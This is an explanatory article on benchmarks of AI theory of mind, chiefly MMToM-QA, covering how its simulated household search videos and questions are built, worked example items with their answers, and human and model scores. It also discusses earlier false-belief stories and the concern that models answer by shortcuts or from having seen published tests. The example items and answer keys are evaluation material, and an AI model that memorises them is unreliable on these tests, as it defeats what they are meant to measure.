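# Testing whether AI models can infer beliefs and goals from video and simulated households

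## What it means to infer beliefs and goals from action

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain or predict what that person does. The term comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists later built tests of it for children, which computer scientists have since adapted for AI models, mostly as short written stories. Some newer tests instead show the model a video of a person, usually looking for an object in a simulated home, and ask what the person wants or believes. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe *MMToM-QA* as the first benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) to test theory of mind with video and text together.

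### A wine glass and a closed cabinet

One scene in MMToM-QA follows Emily, a simulated woman, from the bathroom into the kitchen. She walks past a wine glass in plain view on a table, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads for another cabinet. The kitchen also has a cupcake, but she cannot see it because it is inside the closed microwave. Has Emily been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass?

The cupcake is the better answer. She could have taken the glass from the table, so walking past it is evidence that she did not want it. People open a closed cabinet when they think it might hold what they want. Her route suggests that she wants something she has not yet seen and thinks it may be in one of the cabinets.

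This reasoning about her goal assumes that she noticed the glass. If she was looking the other way when she passed the table, she could still want a wine glass, since most people would look for one in a cabinet. What an observer can infer about her beliefs also depends on her goal. If Emily wants a cupcake, her walk to the cabinet is evidence that she thinks there may be one inside, but if she wants a bag of chips, the same walk is no evidence of what she believes about cupcakes. Many pairs of goal and belief would produce the same few steps, so an observer can only narrow down one by assuming something about the other. The observer also has to assume that Emily is acting sensibly, because a person who wanders at random gives no evidence of either.

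In many of their questions, Jin and colleagues state either a person's goal or her belief and leave the other to be inferred. For example, if a person has been trying to get a bottle of wine, does she think there is one in the fridge? One of the two answer options is always much more likely given what the person has done, but neither is certain.

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from their actions. Belief inference means working out what a person thinks is true from what they have seen and done. The belief may be true or false. None of Emily's cabinets contains a cupcake, so if she opens one expecting to find a cupcake, she has a false belief, but her action still makes sense given that belief.

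Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe the task as mapping observed actions to the mental states that caused them. They point out that some researchers want to know whether a model's answers match people's, while others want to know whether the model reaches them by the same kind of computation. According to a long-standing proposal, people have a rough theory of how beliefs and goals lead to actions, and use it to infer the beliefs and goals behind an action they see. According to rival proposals, people imagine themselves in the other person's place, or link visible features of behaviour directly to mental states. A correct answer on a test does not show which of these processes produced it, or whether any of them did.

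### The Sally-Anne test

The classic test of belief inference goes back to a 1983 study of children by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave it its familiar form, the Sally-Anne test, in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child followed the story.

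The test requires Sally's belief to be false. If she had watched the move, a child could answer correctly by naming the marble's actual location, without considering what Sally believes. When her belief is false, that strategy gives the wrong answer. Children begin to answer correctly at around age four. Psychologists have also built harder versions, such as asking where Anne thinks Sally will look, and a related unexpected-contents task, in which a container holds something other than what its label or appearance suggests.

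The Sally-Anne test converts easily into text. ToMi, a dataset from 2019, contains over 1,000 computer-generated stories modeled on it. In one, Jackson and Chloe are in a hall and a pair of boots is in a bathtub. Jackson leaves, Chloe moves the boots to the pantry, and the model must say where Chloe thinks Jackson will look for them. Researchers can also test large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, by stopping a story at "John thinks that the cat is in the" and measuring the probability the model gives each possible next word. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reports that variations on Sally-Anne became the standard benchmark for language models. Later datasets extended the idea to conversations and to longer chains of beliefs about other people's beliefs.

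### Why success on written stories came under suspicion

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, solved theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-old children, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. Within weeks, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details in Kosinski's stories.

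In one of the original stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves, and then John returns. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. Ullman then replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one, so John can see where the cat is as soon as he walks in. GPT-3.5 still gave a 94% probability that John thinks the cat is in the chest, where he left it. Adding that John looks carefully around the room did not help. Failing to consider that the containers are transparent might excuse this error, but an error in another variation is harder to excuse. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave 99% to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat out of it.

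Ullman argued that one failure should outweigh twenty successes, using an analogy from arithmetic. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it has learned 99% of multiplication. The more natural conclusion is that it memorised the small products.

Kosinski's set contained only false-belief stories, so a model could do well by always naming the place where the object started out. Such a rule is a shortcut, because it uses a regularity in the test to get the right answer without the inference that the test is meant to measure. The problem is worse if the model has already seen the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, probably included the published theory-of-mind tests.

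*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) ran a broader test of 15 models on six tasks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on Kosinski's standard stories about moved objects and 0% on the versions with transparent containers. An older GPT-3 model had done worse than GPT-4 on the standard stories but scored 66.7% on the transparent versions. The paper also compared Kosinski's stories with a reworded sample from ToMi, which mixes in stories where the usual answer is wrong. GPT-4 scored 87% on the first set and 52% on the second, excluding questions about beliefs about beliefs. Some of the subsets were small (there were only 73 stories about moved objects, standard and altered combined), so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the drop from 97.5% to 0% is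 too large to be explained by sample size.

It is less clear whether these failures show a lack of theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered a transparent-container story step by step to find where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often missed the common-sense inference that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that misses this inference might still reason properly about beliefs if it were told what the person had seen. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that trick versions of a test demand extra reasoning, so failures on them do not reflect theory of mind alone.

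Newer models handle altered false-belief stories much better than earlier ones did. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all trained to reason step by step before answering. All four passed the basic Sally-Anne stories. They also solved most of the stories newly written for the study, which followed the principles of Ullman's variations but used wording the models could not have seen before. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned roughly 100% probability to the container where the character would expect the object to be, while the earlier GPT-4o-mini assigned it between 12% and 35%.

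Nearly every model that de Haan and colleagues tested still failed on two kinds of alteration: transparent containers, and objects placed on a container instead of in it. GPT-5 earned half marks on the first kind and none on the second, and the other models earned none on either. In one failure, Claude's reasoning identified the story as a "classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer, which looks much like a shortcut. The researchers prefer another explanation, that the alteration is obvious only to someone who pictures the room, and a model working from words has to derive it. They used two stories per alteration, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

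Models that succeed on stories may also fail to use a belief once they have inferred it. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models play a game in which both must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one condition, the first player knows the second player's profession but the second doesn't know the first's, so both should pick the word that fits the second player. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated this way almost every time, while most of the other 13 models did so in 20–30% of games, often because the first player ignored how little the second one knew. Those other models were mostly small, so the result is more informative about weaker systems than about the best ones.

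### From stories to scenes

A written false-belief story can tell the model what a character doesn't know. In Kosinski's story about the cat, the narrator says that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." Such wording makes it fairly clear which test the model is taking, and Wagner and colleagues complain that current tests of this type make the need for theory of mind obvious. In a video, the model has to see where the person stood, which doors were closed and what was in view at the time. The hope is that a model which must see who looked where cannot rely on the phrasing of a story. A review by Cuzzolin (2026), *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, records a similar recommendation from earlier work, to study theory of mind in complex, open-ended environments where shortcuts are harder to find. Perceptual tests don't remove every cue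 from wording, however, because the question and the answer options are still in words.

Another reason Jin and colleagues, including Ullman, wanted video is that people infer what others think by watching them, hearing about them, or both. Earlier benchmarks had offered only one of these sources at a time, and those with video mostly used simple animations of moving figures.

A test of this kind needs a model that can process images, such as a vision-language model, which accepts images or video frames together with text and answers in text. It also needs scenes for which someone knows the right answer. These are difficult to get with real people because nobody can look up their beliefs. Most designers therefore use a household simulator, a program much like a video game that contains rooms, furniture, objects and a character who moves among them. Jin and colleagues used one called VirtualHome-Social.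 The simulator produces the video and records where every object is, what the character is trying to get and what the character believes at each moment. It also avoids the cost of filming people at home and the invasion of their privacy. However, the character is itself a program, and its behaviour is only as human as its designers made it.

Researchers can then ask a model the same question under three conditions. In the multimodal condition, the model gets both the video and a written description of the scene and the actions. In the text-only condition it gets only the description, and in the video-only condition only the video. The difference matters because the video and the description can each leave out information that the other contains. In Emily's kitchen, the description places a wine glass on a table and a cupcake in the microwave, but it doesn't mention that she walked right past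 the glass. The video shows her passing the glass, but the cupcake is hidden behind the closed microwave door.

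## How MMToM-QA turns a simulated search into a question

Jin and colleagues generated Emily's search with a program that furnishes an apartment, gives a simulated person something to look for and films the search. A second program works out which goals and beliefs could explain what the person did, and the questions are based on its results. The correct answers therefore depend on how the first program makes simulated people behave.

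### The simulated person

Xavier Puig and colleagues built VirtualHome-Social, the simulator used to make the videos, for *Watch-And-Help* (2020). *Watch-And-Help* tests whether an AI agent can infer a person's goal and then help achieve it. The agent watches a simulated person do a household task once, then joins that person in an unfamiliar apartment, where the two try to finish the same task as fast as possible. Three members of that team, Tianmin Shu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Antonio Torralba, later worked on MMToM-QA, which reuses the simulator and the planner, the program that chooses the simulated person's actions.

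To make a video, the generator picks an apartment, a goal such as getting a cupcake, and a starting situation. Every apartment has a bedroom, a kitchen, a living room and a bathroom. The average apartment has about 16 containers and surfaces, such as fridges, cabinets and tables, and about 26 objects of 12 kinds.

The planner then models the person as an agent in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that acts on beliefs because it sees only part of the world. The model keeps the actual state of the apartment separate from what the person believes about it. A belief is a set of probabilities, one for each place where an object might be. The person chooses actions that should lead to the goal given those probabilities, then updates the probabilities after seeing what happens.

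Suppose Emily wants a cupcake and thinks it is equally likely to be in any of eight cabinets or the microwave, so each place has a probability of 1/9. If she opens the sixth cabinet and finds no cupcake, the probability for that cabinet drops to zero and the probability for each of the other eight places rises to 1/8. It then makes sense for her to look in one of those places next.

The simulated person sees every object in the room she is in, except those inside closed containers, no matter which way she is facing. Emily therefore can't miss the wine glass by looking the other way, as a real person might. This makes her easier to interpret than a real person, because an observer who knows which room she is in and which doors she has opened also knows what she has seen.

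According to Jin and colleagues, who cite *Watch-And-Help*, earlier work verified that this planner produces human-like plans. As the planner moves the person around, the simulator renders a video in which each frame records colour and distance from the camera. It also saves a ground-truth record of the objects, actions, goal and beliefs.

### Ruling explanations in and out

To write a fair question, the generator needs more than the record of the person's goal and beliefs. It needs two answer options that a viewer can distinguish by watching what the person does. Emily's first few steps might fit a search for a cupcake, a salmon or a plate equally well, and a viewer could then only guess which one the program had set as her goal.

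It finds them with an ideal observer, a program that follows the search with more information than any viewer has. The program has an exact record of what the person saw at each step, and it can run the person's own planner. At each step it keeps a list of the combinations of goal and belief that are still possible.

The ideal observer removes beliefs that contradict what the person has seen. Once Emily has looked inside the sixth cabinet and seen no cupcake, she cannot believe that it contains one. For each remaining combination of goal and belief, the ideal observer runs the planner to simulate what someone with that combination would do. If the simulated actions differ from what Emily did, it should remove the combination.

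The paper's appendix reverses this last rule, stating that the ideal observer eliminates a hypothesis if the simulated actions are "consistent" with the person's actual ones. Taken literally, that would eliminate every explanation that fits the behaviour and keep the ones that don't, so the example questions would have the wrong answers. The word must be a slip for "inconsistent". The code doesn't settle whether this is a slip, because Jin and colleagues' guide to it lists scripts for their own answering method and for testing GPT-4, but none for generating questions.

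MMToM-QA also doesn't specify how closely the simulated actions have to match the real ones, which matters when several actions are equally sensible. If Emily has no reason to prefer one closed cabinet to another, a simulated Emily might go to the second cabinet while the original goes to the fourth. Requiring an identical path would then rule out a good explanation.

To make a question, the generator uses a hypothesis that is still on the list as the correct option and one that the ideal observer has ruled out as the wrong option. The correct option doesn't have to be the goal that the program actually gave the person. If the program had sent Emily to find a salmon, "a cupcake" could still be the right answer when the alternative is "a wine glass", because her behaviour fits a search for a cupcake but not for a wine glass. The correct option is the one that fits her behaviour better, which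 is a fairer test for someone who has only watched her.

### From records to 600 questions

Simple templates produce the first version of the written description, which GPT-4 then rewrites to improve the grammar and vary the phrasing. The prompt includes an instruction not to change the meaning and an example in which three stiff sentences, saying that there is nothing in the "1st", "3rd" and "2nd kitchencabinet", become one sentence saying that the first three cabinets are empty. The result can still be inconsistent. In one published example, the description of the kitchen lists an oven but no stove, yet the person then walks up to a stove and opens it.

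The description has one part about the apartment and one about the person's actions. The part about the apartment includes the contents of closed containers, which the person in the video often doesn't know. A model that reads it has to distinguish what is in the fridge from what the person thinks is in it.

Jin and colleagues produced 600 questions from 134 videos, an average of about 4.5 per video. Each question about a video is set at a different moment, and its clip stops there so the model can't see what the person does next. Half the questions are about beliefs and half about goals. Each has two options, so random guessing would get 50%.

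MMToM-QA provides a separate set of 1,000 training videos, labelled with the true locations, goals and beliefs but without example questions. A model is meant to learn from these videos how people search a home, then apply that knowledge to kinds of questions it has not practised.

The paper reports that full videos average 1,462 frames and 36 actions, while the clips that accompany questions average 1,902 frames. The average for clips can be higher, even though each clip is only part of a video, because each video is counted once in the first average but once per question in the second. A long search has more moments to ask about, so long videos probably supply more of the questions and raise the second average.

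The paper also reports an average of 1,595 tokens of text per question. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. In English a token is about four characters long, so 1,595 tokens would be more than 6,000 characters. But the file of questions that Jin and colleagues released is only 1.06 megabytes, or fewer than 1,800 characters for each of the 600 questions, and the examples printed in the paper are only a few hundred words long. The figure of 1,595 therefore looks like a count of characters, and the texts are probably about a quarter as long as reported.

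### Questions about beliefs

The belief questions come in three types, with 100 questions each. Every question names an object the person might be looking for and asks whether the person thinks it is in a particular container.

Type 1.1 covers true beliefs. In one example, Elizabeth walks from the bathroom to the kitchen, where she opens and closes the oven and all four cabinets. She then goes to the fridge and is about to open it. If she has been trying to get a bottle of wine, does she think there is one in the fridge? The correct answer is yes, because she would have little reason to open the fridge if she thought it had no wine. The fridge does contain a bottle of wine, so her belief is true.

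Type 1.2 covers false beliefs. In one example, Jennifer is in the living room, about to open a cabinet. It holds a plate, a bag of chips, a bottle of wine and a few other things, but no cupcake. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet? The correct answer is again that she does, because that belief explains why she is opening it.

The two types differ only in what the container really holds, which doesn't affect the answer. A model that confuses what Jennifer believes with what is actually in the cabinet will do well on type 1.1 and badly on type 1.2. The Sally-Anne test uses a false belief for the same purpose, but a child in that test knows what Sally saw and has to say where she will look, while a model in MMToM-QA sees where Jennifer is looking and has to say what she believes. Jennifer's belief is false because she doesn't know where the cupcakes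 are and guesses wrong, not because someone moved them without her knowledge.

Type 1.3 requires the model to remember more than the latest action. Charles is in the kitchen. He opens and closes the seventh cabinet, does the same with the sixth, and then heads for the dishwasher, passing the fridge without opening it. If he has been trying to get a salmon, does he think there is one in the fridge? The correct answer is no, because he still hasn't found a salmon and he isn't going back to check the fridge. Charles happens to be right, since the salmon is in the oven.

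In this example, the video shows Charles passing the fridge, while the written description lists the two cabinets and the dishwasher but never mentions that he passed it. The example also relies more on the planner than the other two do. A real person might skip the fridge because he prefers to check the cabinets first or didn't think of it. The inference works if people generally check a likely place when they are next to it.

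### Questions about goals

The goal questions come in four types of 75 questions. Each question names two objects and asks which one the person has been trying to get.

In type 2.1 questions, the person is heading for a container that holds one of the two objects given as options, and has already seen the other one and left it. For example, James opens and closes the oven, the fridge and the microwave, then walks to the living room and approaches a cabinet. The model must decide whether he has been trying to get a bottle of wine or an apple. The answer is the wine, because he could have taken one of the two apples in the fridge. He hasn't yet seen any wine, and there is a bottle in the cabinet. The cabinet also contains two more apples, so the model has to consider what James saw earlier as well as where he is going.

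Type 2.2 adds a false belief to the question itself. Mark walks towards the seventh kitchen cabinet, which contains a water glass. The question includes the premise that Mark thinks there isn't a water glass inside, and the test-taker must decide whether he has been trying to get a water glass or a cupcake. The answer is a cupcake, since someone who wants a water glass would not choose a cabinet that he thinks has none. The kitchen's cupcakes are actually in the fridge, so anyone who goes by what is in the cabinet will pick the water glass and be wrong.

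Type 2.3 questions ask about a person's goal after they have looked inside a container. In one example, Mary has already opened five containers in the kitchen when she opens the first cabinet, which contains a bag of chips, and closes it without taking them. Has she been trying to get the chips or a condiment bottle? The chips were a reasonable guess as she walked towards the cabinet, but she left them there, so the answer is the condiment bottle. There is one in the microwave, which she has not opened yet.

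In type 2.4, the right answer is an object that is still some distance away, in a place the person may search later. In one example, William opens and closes the first kitchen cabinet, then walks towards the fifth. The choice is between a wine glass and a dish bowl as the object he has been trying to get. The answer is the dish bowl, because there is one in the dishwasher on the right side of the room and the video shows William moving that way. He may be planning to check everything on that side. This reasoning depends on where the dishwasher is and which direction William is walking, and neither is in the written description.

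William's question can also be answered by elimination. According to the description, the first cabinet contained a wine glass, and William closed the cabinet without taking it. That rules out the wine glass and leaves only the dish bowl, so a model could answer correctly without working out where William is going. One example isn't enough to judge the other 74 questions of this type, but it shows that a question doesn't always require the skill its type is meant to test.

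### Emily's kitchen, step by step

Emily's search illustrates the whole procedure. By the end of her clip, she has walked past the wine glass, looked in the sixth cabinet and set off for the fourth.

The wine glass is in the open and in the same room as the simulated person, so the rule about what she can see guarantees that she has noticed it. If she wanted a wine glass, the planner would send her to the table to pick it up, but she goes to a cabinet instead. Whatever she believes about the cabinets, going there makes no sense if she wants a wine glass and already knows where one is. The ideal observer therefore rules out the wine glass as her goal.

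The cupcake stays on the list because checking one closed cabinet after another is a reasonable way to look for something she hasn't seen. The question's two options are then the cupcake and the wine glass.

A viewer has to reconstruct what Emily saw. From the video alone, the viewer can't be sure that she passed up only the glass, because there might also have been a cupcake in the sixth cabinet or outside the camera's view. If so, she would have rejected both objects, and neither option would look better. The written description removes this doubt by placing the cupcake in the microwave.

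Jin and colleagues say that a model must combine the video and the description to answer this question confidently, though either source alone already favours the right answer. Someone who has watched Emily ignore the glass has a good reason to choose the other option, even without knowing where the cupcake is. The description alone could be enough for someone who knows the simulator's rule about what people can see, since it says that Emily and the glass were both in the kitchen. Jin and colleagues don't claim that every question needs both sources, and some can be answered well from one.

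### What "more likely" means

Each question asks which of two statements is "more likely to be true". This wording seems to clash with the ideal observer, which rules out one statement entirely.

The ideal observer assumes that the person notices everything in view and behaves as the planner would. Under those assumptions, Emily can't be looking for a wine glass. But people sometimes overlook things, change their minds, or want a different glass from the one on the table. A viewer who allows for this will think that the wine glass is unlikely but not impossible. The wording "more likely" allows for that possibility, although the answer key still comes from the planner.

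The belief questions are also imprecise because their answer options leave out uncertainty. Elizabeth opened five other containers before she reached the fridge. If she had been sure that the wine was in the fridge, she would presumably have gone there first. Her behaviour shows only that she thinks the wine could be there and that the fridge is worth checking. The two answer options are that she thinks there is wine in the fridge and that she thinks there isn't. The first describes her state of mind better, but "she thinks there might be some" would be more accurate. The planner can represent such a belief because it works with probabilities.

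To check whether people agreed with the planner's answers, Jin and colleagues tested 120 of the 600 questions on 180 people recruited online. Five people answered each question with both video and text, five with only the text and five with only the video. They report that for each question in the sample, most participants chose the intended answer. People who had both video and text were right 93% of the time.

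This is good evidence that the answer key matches ordinary judgement about these scenes. It is weaker evidence about any single question. With five people per version, a majority can be as small as three to two, and the other 480 questions were not checked this way. The participants also judged only which of two explanations was better, so their agreement does not show that the simulated people search the way real people do.

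### A narrow slice of theory of mind

Every video in MMToM-QA shows one person looking for things at home. A goal is always an object to get, and a belief is always about whether an object is in a certain container. Nobody talks, helps, hides anything or lies. Because each scene has only one person, the questions can't cover what one person thinks another believes, as many written tests do. Jin and colleagues say they would like to cover more varied situations, and they mention adding desires, emotions and constraints.

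The scope is narrow because the ideal observer can only rule out an explanation if it can simulate what someone with that goal and belief would do. This is feasible for a search through cabinets, but it would be much harder for someone trying to comfort a friend or hide a mistake, because no one has a reliable planner for such behaviour.

MMToM-QA is broader than earlier benchmarks in that it asks about both goals and beliefs. The written tests in the paper's comparison ask mainly about beliefs and knowledge, and the common ones don't ask about goals. The three earlier video tests in the comparison ask about goals, preferences or relationships, but not beliefs.

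MMToM-QA also includes a second, smaller test that comes closer to real behaviour, with 120 questions about 40 videos. Three people who had never used the system controlled the character, in two apartments that appear in neither the main test nor the training videos. The character's movements therefore reflect what a human saw, remembered and decided to try next. However, the researchers assigned the people's goals and the questions came from the same generator, so the correct answers still depend on its assumptions about how a sensible person searches.

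## How people and general-purpose models score on MMToM-QA

Jin and colleagues gave the MMToM-QA questions to people and to eight general-purpose models. People did well with video and text together and were less accurate when either was missing. The models, all from 2023 or earlier, scored close to 50% overall, about the same as random guessing, but some were almost always right on one type of question and almost always wrong on another.

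### What people can tell from video and from text

The 180 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies. Five of them answered each of the 120 sampled questions in each condition, for a total of 1,800 answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question type | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 95.8 | 96.0 | 69.1 |
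| 1.2 False belief | 96.7 | 95.8 | 64.3 |
| 1.3 Belief over a longer search | 100 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| **All belief questions** | 97.5 | 91.0 | 73.3 |
| 2.1 Goal, given a true belief | 90.0 | 85.8 | 58.5 |
| 2.2 Goal, given a false belief | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| 2.3 Goal, after looking in a container | 83.3 | 65.0 | 76.7 |
| 2.4 Goal, object still far away | 88.9 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
| **All goal questions** | 88.5 | 74.0 | 64.6 |
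| **Overall** | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |

On types 1.1 and 1.2, people did as well with the written description alone as with the description and video together. In the Elizabeth and wine example, the question states her goal and the description states her latest action, which is all a reader needs. Jin and colleagues point out that written theory-of-mind tests have mostly asked about true and false beliefs, as these two types do.

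Type 1.3 differs because it depends on a container that the person passed without opening. The text description may omit that moment, as it does when Charles passes the fridge, and accuracy fell from 100% to 81.3% without the video. People who had only the video did slightly better than people who had only the text.

Without the video, accuracy fell more on goal inference, from 88.5% to 74.0%. The drop of about 21 points on type 2.4 is easy to understand, since the description leaves out which way William was walking. The 18-point drop on type 2.3 is more surprising, because the description in Mary's case includes both the chips in the cabinet and her closing it again. But these facts are in different parts of a long text, and some readers may not have connected them. Someone watching the video sees her look inside and shut the door, which may be why people did better on type 2.3 with only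 the video than with only the text.

Video alone was the hardest condition overall. Jin and colleagues note that the camera shows only part of the home and that some objects are hidden behind or inside others. Accuracy fell below 70% even on types 1.1 and 1.2, where a viewer who sees someone reach for a cabinet doesn't need to know what is in it. Some viewers may have been unsure which cabinet the person was reaching for, since a kitchen could have up to eight.

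The sample had only about 17 questions per type, so a gap of a few points between two types could easily be chance. The larger drops are more trustworthy, and they mean that a model should be compared with people who received the same input. For a model that reads only the description, the human score to use is 82.5%, not 93%.

### How the first models did

Jin and colleagues tested four language models on the text alone: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and the much smaller GPT-J and LLaMA 2. They tested four vision-language models on text and video together and on video alone. One was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The other three, InstructBLIP, LLaVA and Video-LLaMA 2, are smaller models that researchers can download and run. In the main comparison, the models received no example questions and no extra training on the benchmark's videos.

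The next table gives their scores by type, in percent. It leaves out Video-LLaMA 2, which scored 40.2% overall with both sources, and LLaMA 2, which scored 50.3% on text.

| Question type | GPT-4V, both | InstructBLIP, both | LLaVA, both | GPT-4, text | GPT-3.5, text | GPT-J, text | GPT-4V, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 94 | 62 | 46 | 97 | 81 | 56 | 64 |
| 1.2 False belief | 13 | 52 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 53 | 34 |
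| 1.3 Longer search | 59 | 32 | 69 | 77 | 39 | 38 | 39 |
| 2.1 Goal, true belief | 56 | 47 | 65 | 48 | 47 | 52 | 55 |
| 2.2 Goal, false belief | 27 | 29 | 23 | 43 | 16 | 51 | 27 |
| 2.3 Goal, after looking | 4 | 43 | 40 | 3 | 21 | 51 | 48 |
| 2.4 Goal, far away | 52 | 60 | 48 | 43 | 48 | 56 | 56 |
| **Overall** | 44.0 | 46.7 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 38.3 | 50.7 | 46.0 |

The paper reports an overall score of 44.0% for GPT-4V with both sources, but the model's scores by question type average 45.0%, so the overall score seems to contain a small arithmetic error. The difference doesn't affect any comparison here.

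GPT-J and GPT-4 have similar overall scores, 50.7% and 48.0%, but their scores on individual question types differ. GPT-J scored between 38% and 56% on every type, roughly what guessing would produce. GPT-4 scored 97% on true-belief questions and 12% on false-belief questions. Those two scores average 54.5%, so an overall figure makes GPT-4 look as if it were guessing, even though its answers followed a fairly consistent pattern.

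Jin and colleagues describe the models other than GPT-4 and GPT-4V as close to random guessing on all question types without a special prompting method. That fits GPT-J but not GPT-3.5, which had nearly the same gap between its true-belief and false-belief scores as GPT-4, or LLaVA, which got only 14% of the false-belief questions right.

### Why a score far below 50% is informative

GPT-4V answered 13 of the 100 type 1.2 questions correctly, whereas random guessing would give between 40 and 60 correct answers about 96% of the time. On type 2.3 it got 3 out of 75 right, which is just as far from what guessing would produce. Reversing all its answers would give scores of 87% and 96%. To be wrong this often, GPT-4V must have reliably distinguished the two options by responding to something in the question or the scene that is connected with the right answer but led it to choose the wrong one.

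A model can also score very low simply because it doesn't choose either option, which earns no credit. When Jin and colleagues added one worked example to LLaVA's prompt, its overall score with both sources fell to 3.8%, because it had trouble with the longer prompt and often failed to answer "a" or "b". This probably doesn't explain GPT-4V's errors, since the model answered 94% of the type 1.1 questions correctly in the same format.

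Jin and colleagues think that GPT-4 and GPT-4V understand from the text what is really in the home but confuse it with what the person believes. In one of their examples, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. In the question, she has been trying to get a water glass. GPT-4 chose the answer that she thinks there is no water glass inside. That matches what is in the microwave, but it doesn't explain why she is opening it.

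GPT-4 scored 97% on type 1.1 and 12% on type 1.2, close to what it would score by always answering from the actual contents of the container. People given the same text scored about 96% on both types, so the text contained enough information to answer correctly.

Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V makes errors on type 2.3 questions because it assumes the person's goal must be one of the objects in the container she opens. It would therefore choose the chips that Mary left in the cabinet. The same assumption would also cause errors on type 2.2, such as choosing the water glass as Mark's goal.

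This explanation doesn't by itself account for GPT-4V's score of only 56% on type 2.1. In these questions, the person is heading for a container that holds the right answer, so a model that assumes people want what is in the container should do well. One reason for the low score could be that some of these containers hold both of the objects in question, like the cabinet with wine and apples that James approaches.

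GPT-4V's results with video alone are also hard to explain this way. Without the description, it had no list of what was in each closed container, yet it scored much higher on true beliefs (64%) than on false ones (34%). It may have relied on general knowledge of where people keep things, if the objects in the true-belief questions happened to be in more typical places. It also scored just 27% on type 2.2. These questions mention one of the two objects an extra time, in the part about what the person doesn't believe, and the model may have favoured that object because of the repetition.

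Type 2.3 fits the explanation better. GPT-4V scored 48% on it with video alone and 4% when it was also given the description, which lists what is in the container.

Jin and colleagues also ran the models on the 120 questions about videos in which a human, not the planner, controlled the character. GPT-4V, with video and text, scored 93% on true beliefs, 37% on false beliefs and 13% on type 2.3. GPT-4, with text, scored 100%, 32% and 13%. These scores are less extreme, and each type had only about 15 to 25 questions. But the pattern is the same, so the errors don't seem to come from how the planner moves the simulated people. The paper gives no human scores for this smaller set.

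### Eight frames from a long video

The clips average 1,902 frames, but Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4V eight evenly spaced frames from each, or about one in every 240. They gave 6 frames to LLaVA, 16 to InstructBLIP and 30 to Video-LLaMA 2. They followed earlier work in sampling so few. A full video shows 36 actions on average, so GPT-4V's eight frames would leave out more than three-quarters of the actions even if each frame showed a different one.

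In Emily's search, the moment she walks past the wine glass could easily fall between two frames. The model might then see her enter the kitchen and stand at a cabinet, but not see her ignore the glass. GPT-4V scored 46.0% with video alone, well below people's 68.9%, but its score doesn't show whether it misinterpreted the behaviour or never saw it.

The missing frames probably didn't cause GPT-4V's most striking errors when it had both the video and the description. GPT-4 received no video and got nearly the same scores on true beliefs, false beliefs and type 2.3. GPT-4V therefore seems to have relied mainly on the description. People given only the description scored 82.5%.

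Other models were given more frames than GPT-4V and still did poorly. With video alone, InstructBLIP scored 50.8% and Video-LLaMA 2 scored 46.0%. These models were weaker to begin with, so their results don't show how GPT-4V would have done with 30 frames, or with all 1,902.

### Attempts to raise the scores

Jin and colleagues tried several standard ways to improve the same models' answers, but none improved a model on every type of question. Asking for step-by-step reasoning left GPT-4V's score almost unchanged at 45.7% and lowered GPT-4's score on text from 48.0% to 44.7%. Including one worked example in the prompt raised GPT-4V's score to 54.5%, but including two raised it only to 48.5%.

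GPT-4 gained the most from examples. With two of them, its score on text rose to 66.2%, still 16 points below people who read the same descriptions. Its score rose from 43% to 100% on question type 2.2 but fell to zero on type 2.3. Adding video captions to the description raised GPT-4's overall score less, to 56.2%.

Two other attempts used prompting methods designed for theory-of-mind stories. SimToM has the model reduce the story to what the character knows, then answer from that. It raised GPT-4 only to 52.5%. SymbolicToM keeps a record of what each character believes and gives the model only the relevant sentences. Because MMToM-QA has one person per scene, this meant keeping only the sentences that mention the objects in the question.

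With SymbolicToM, GPT-4 scored 63.0% overall, and its score on false beliefs rose from 12% to 61%. Some of its trouble with false beliefs therefore came from having to pick out the relevant facts in a long description. However, it got every type 2.3 question wrong. SymbolicToM had reached 100% on ToMi, the earlier set of Sally-Anne stories. Jin and colleagues attribute that score to ToMi's short action sequences and small number of objects and places.

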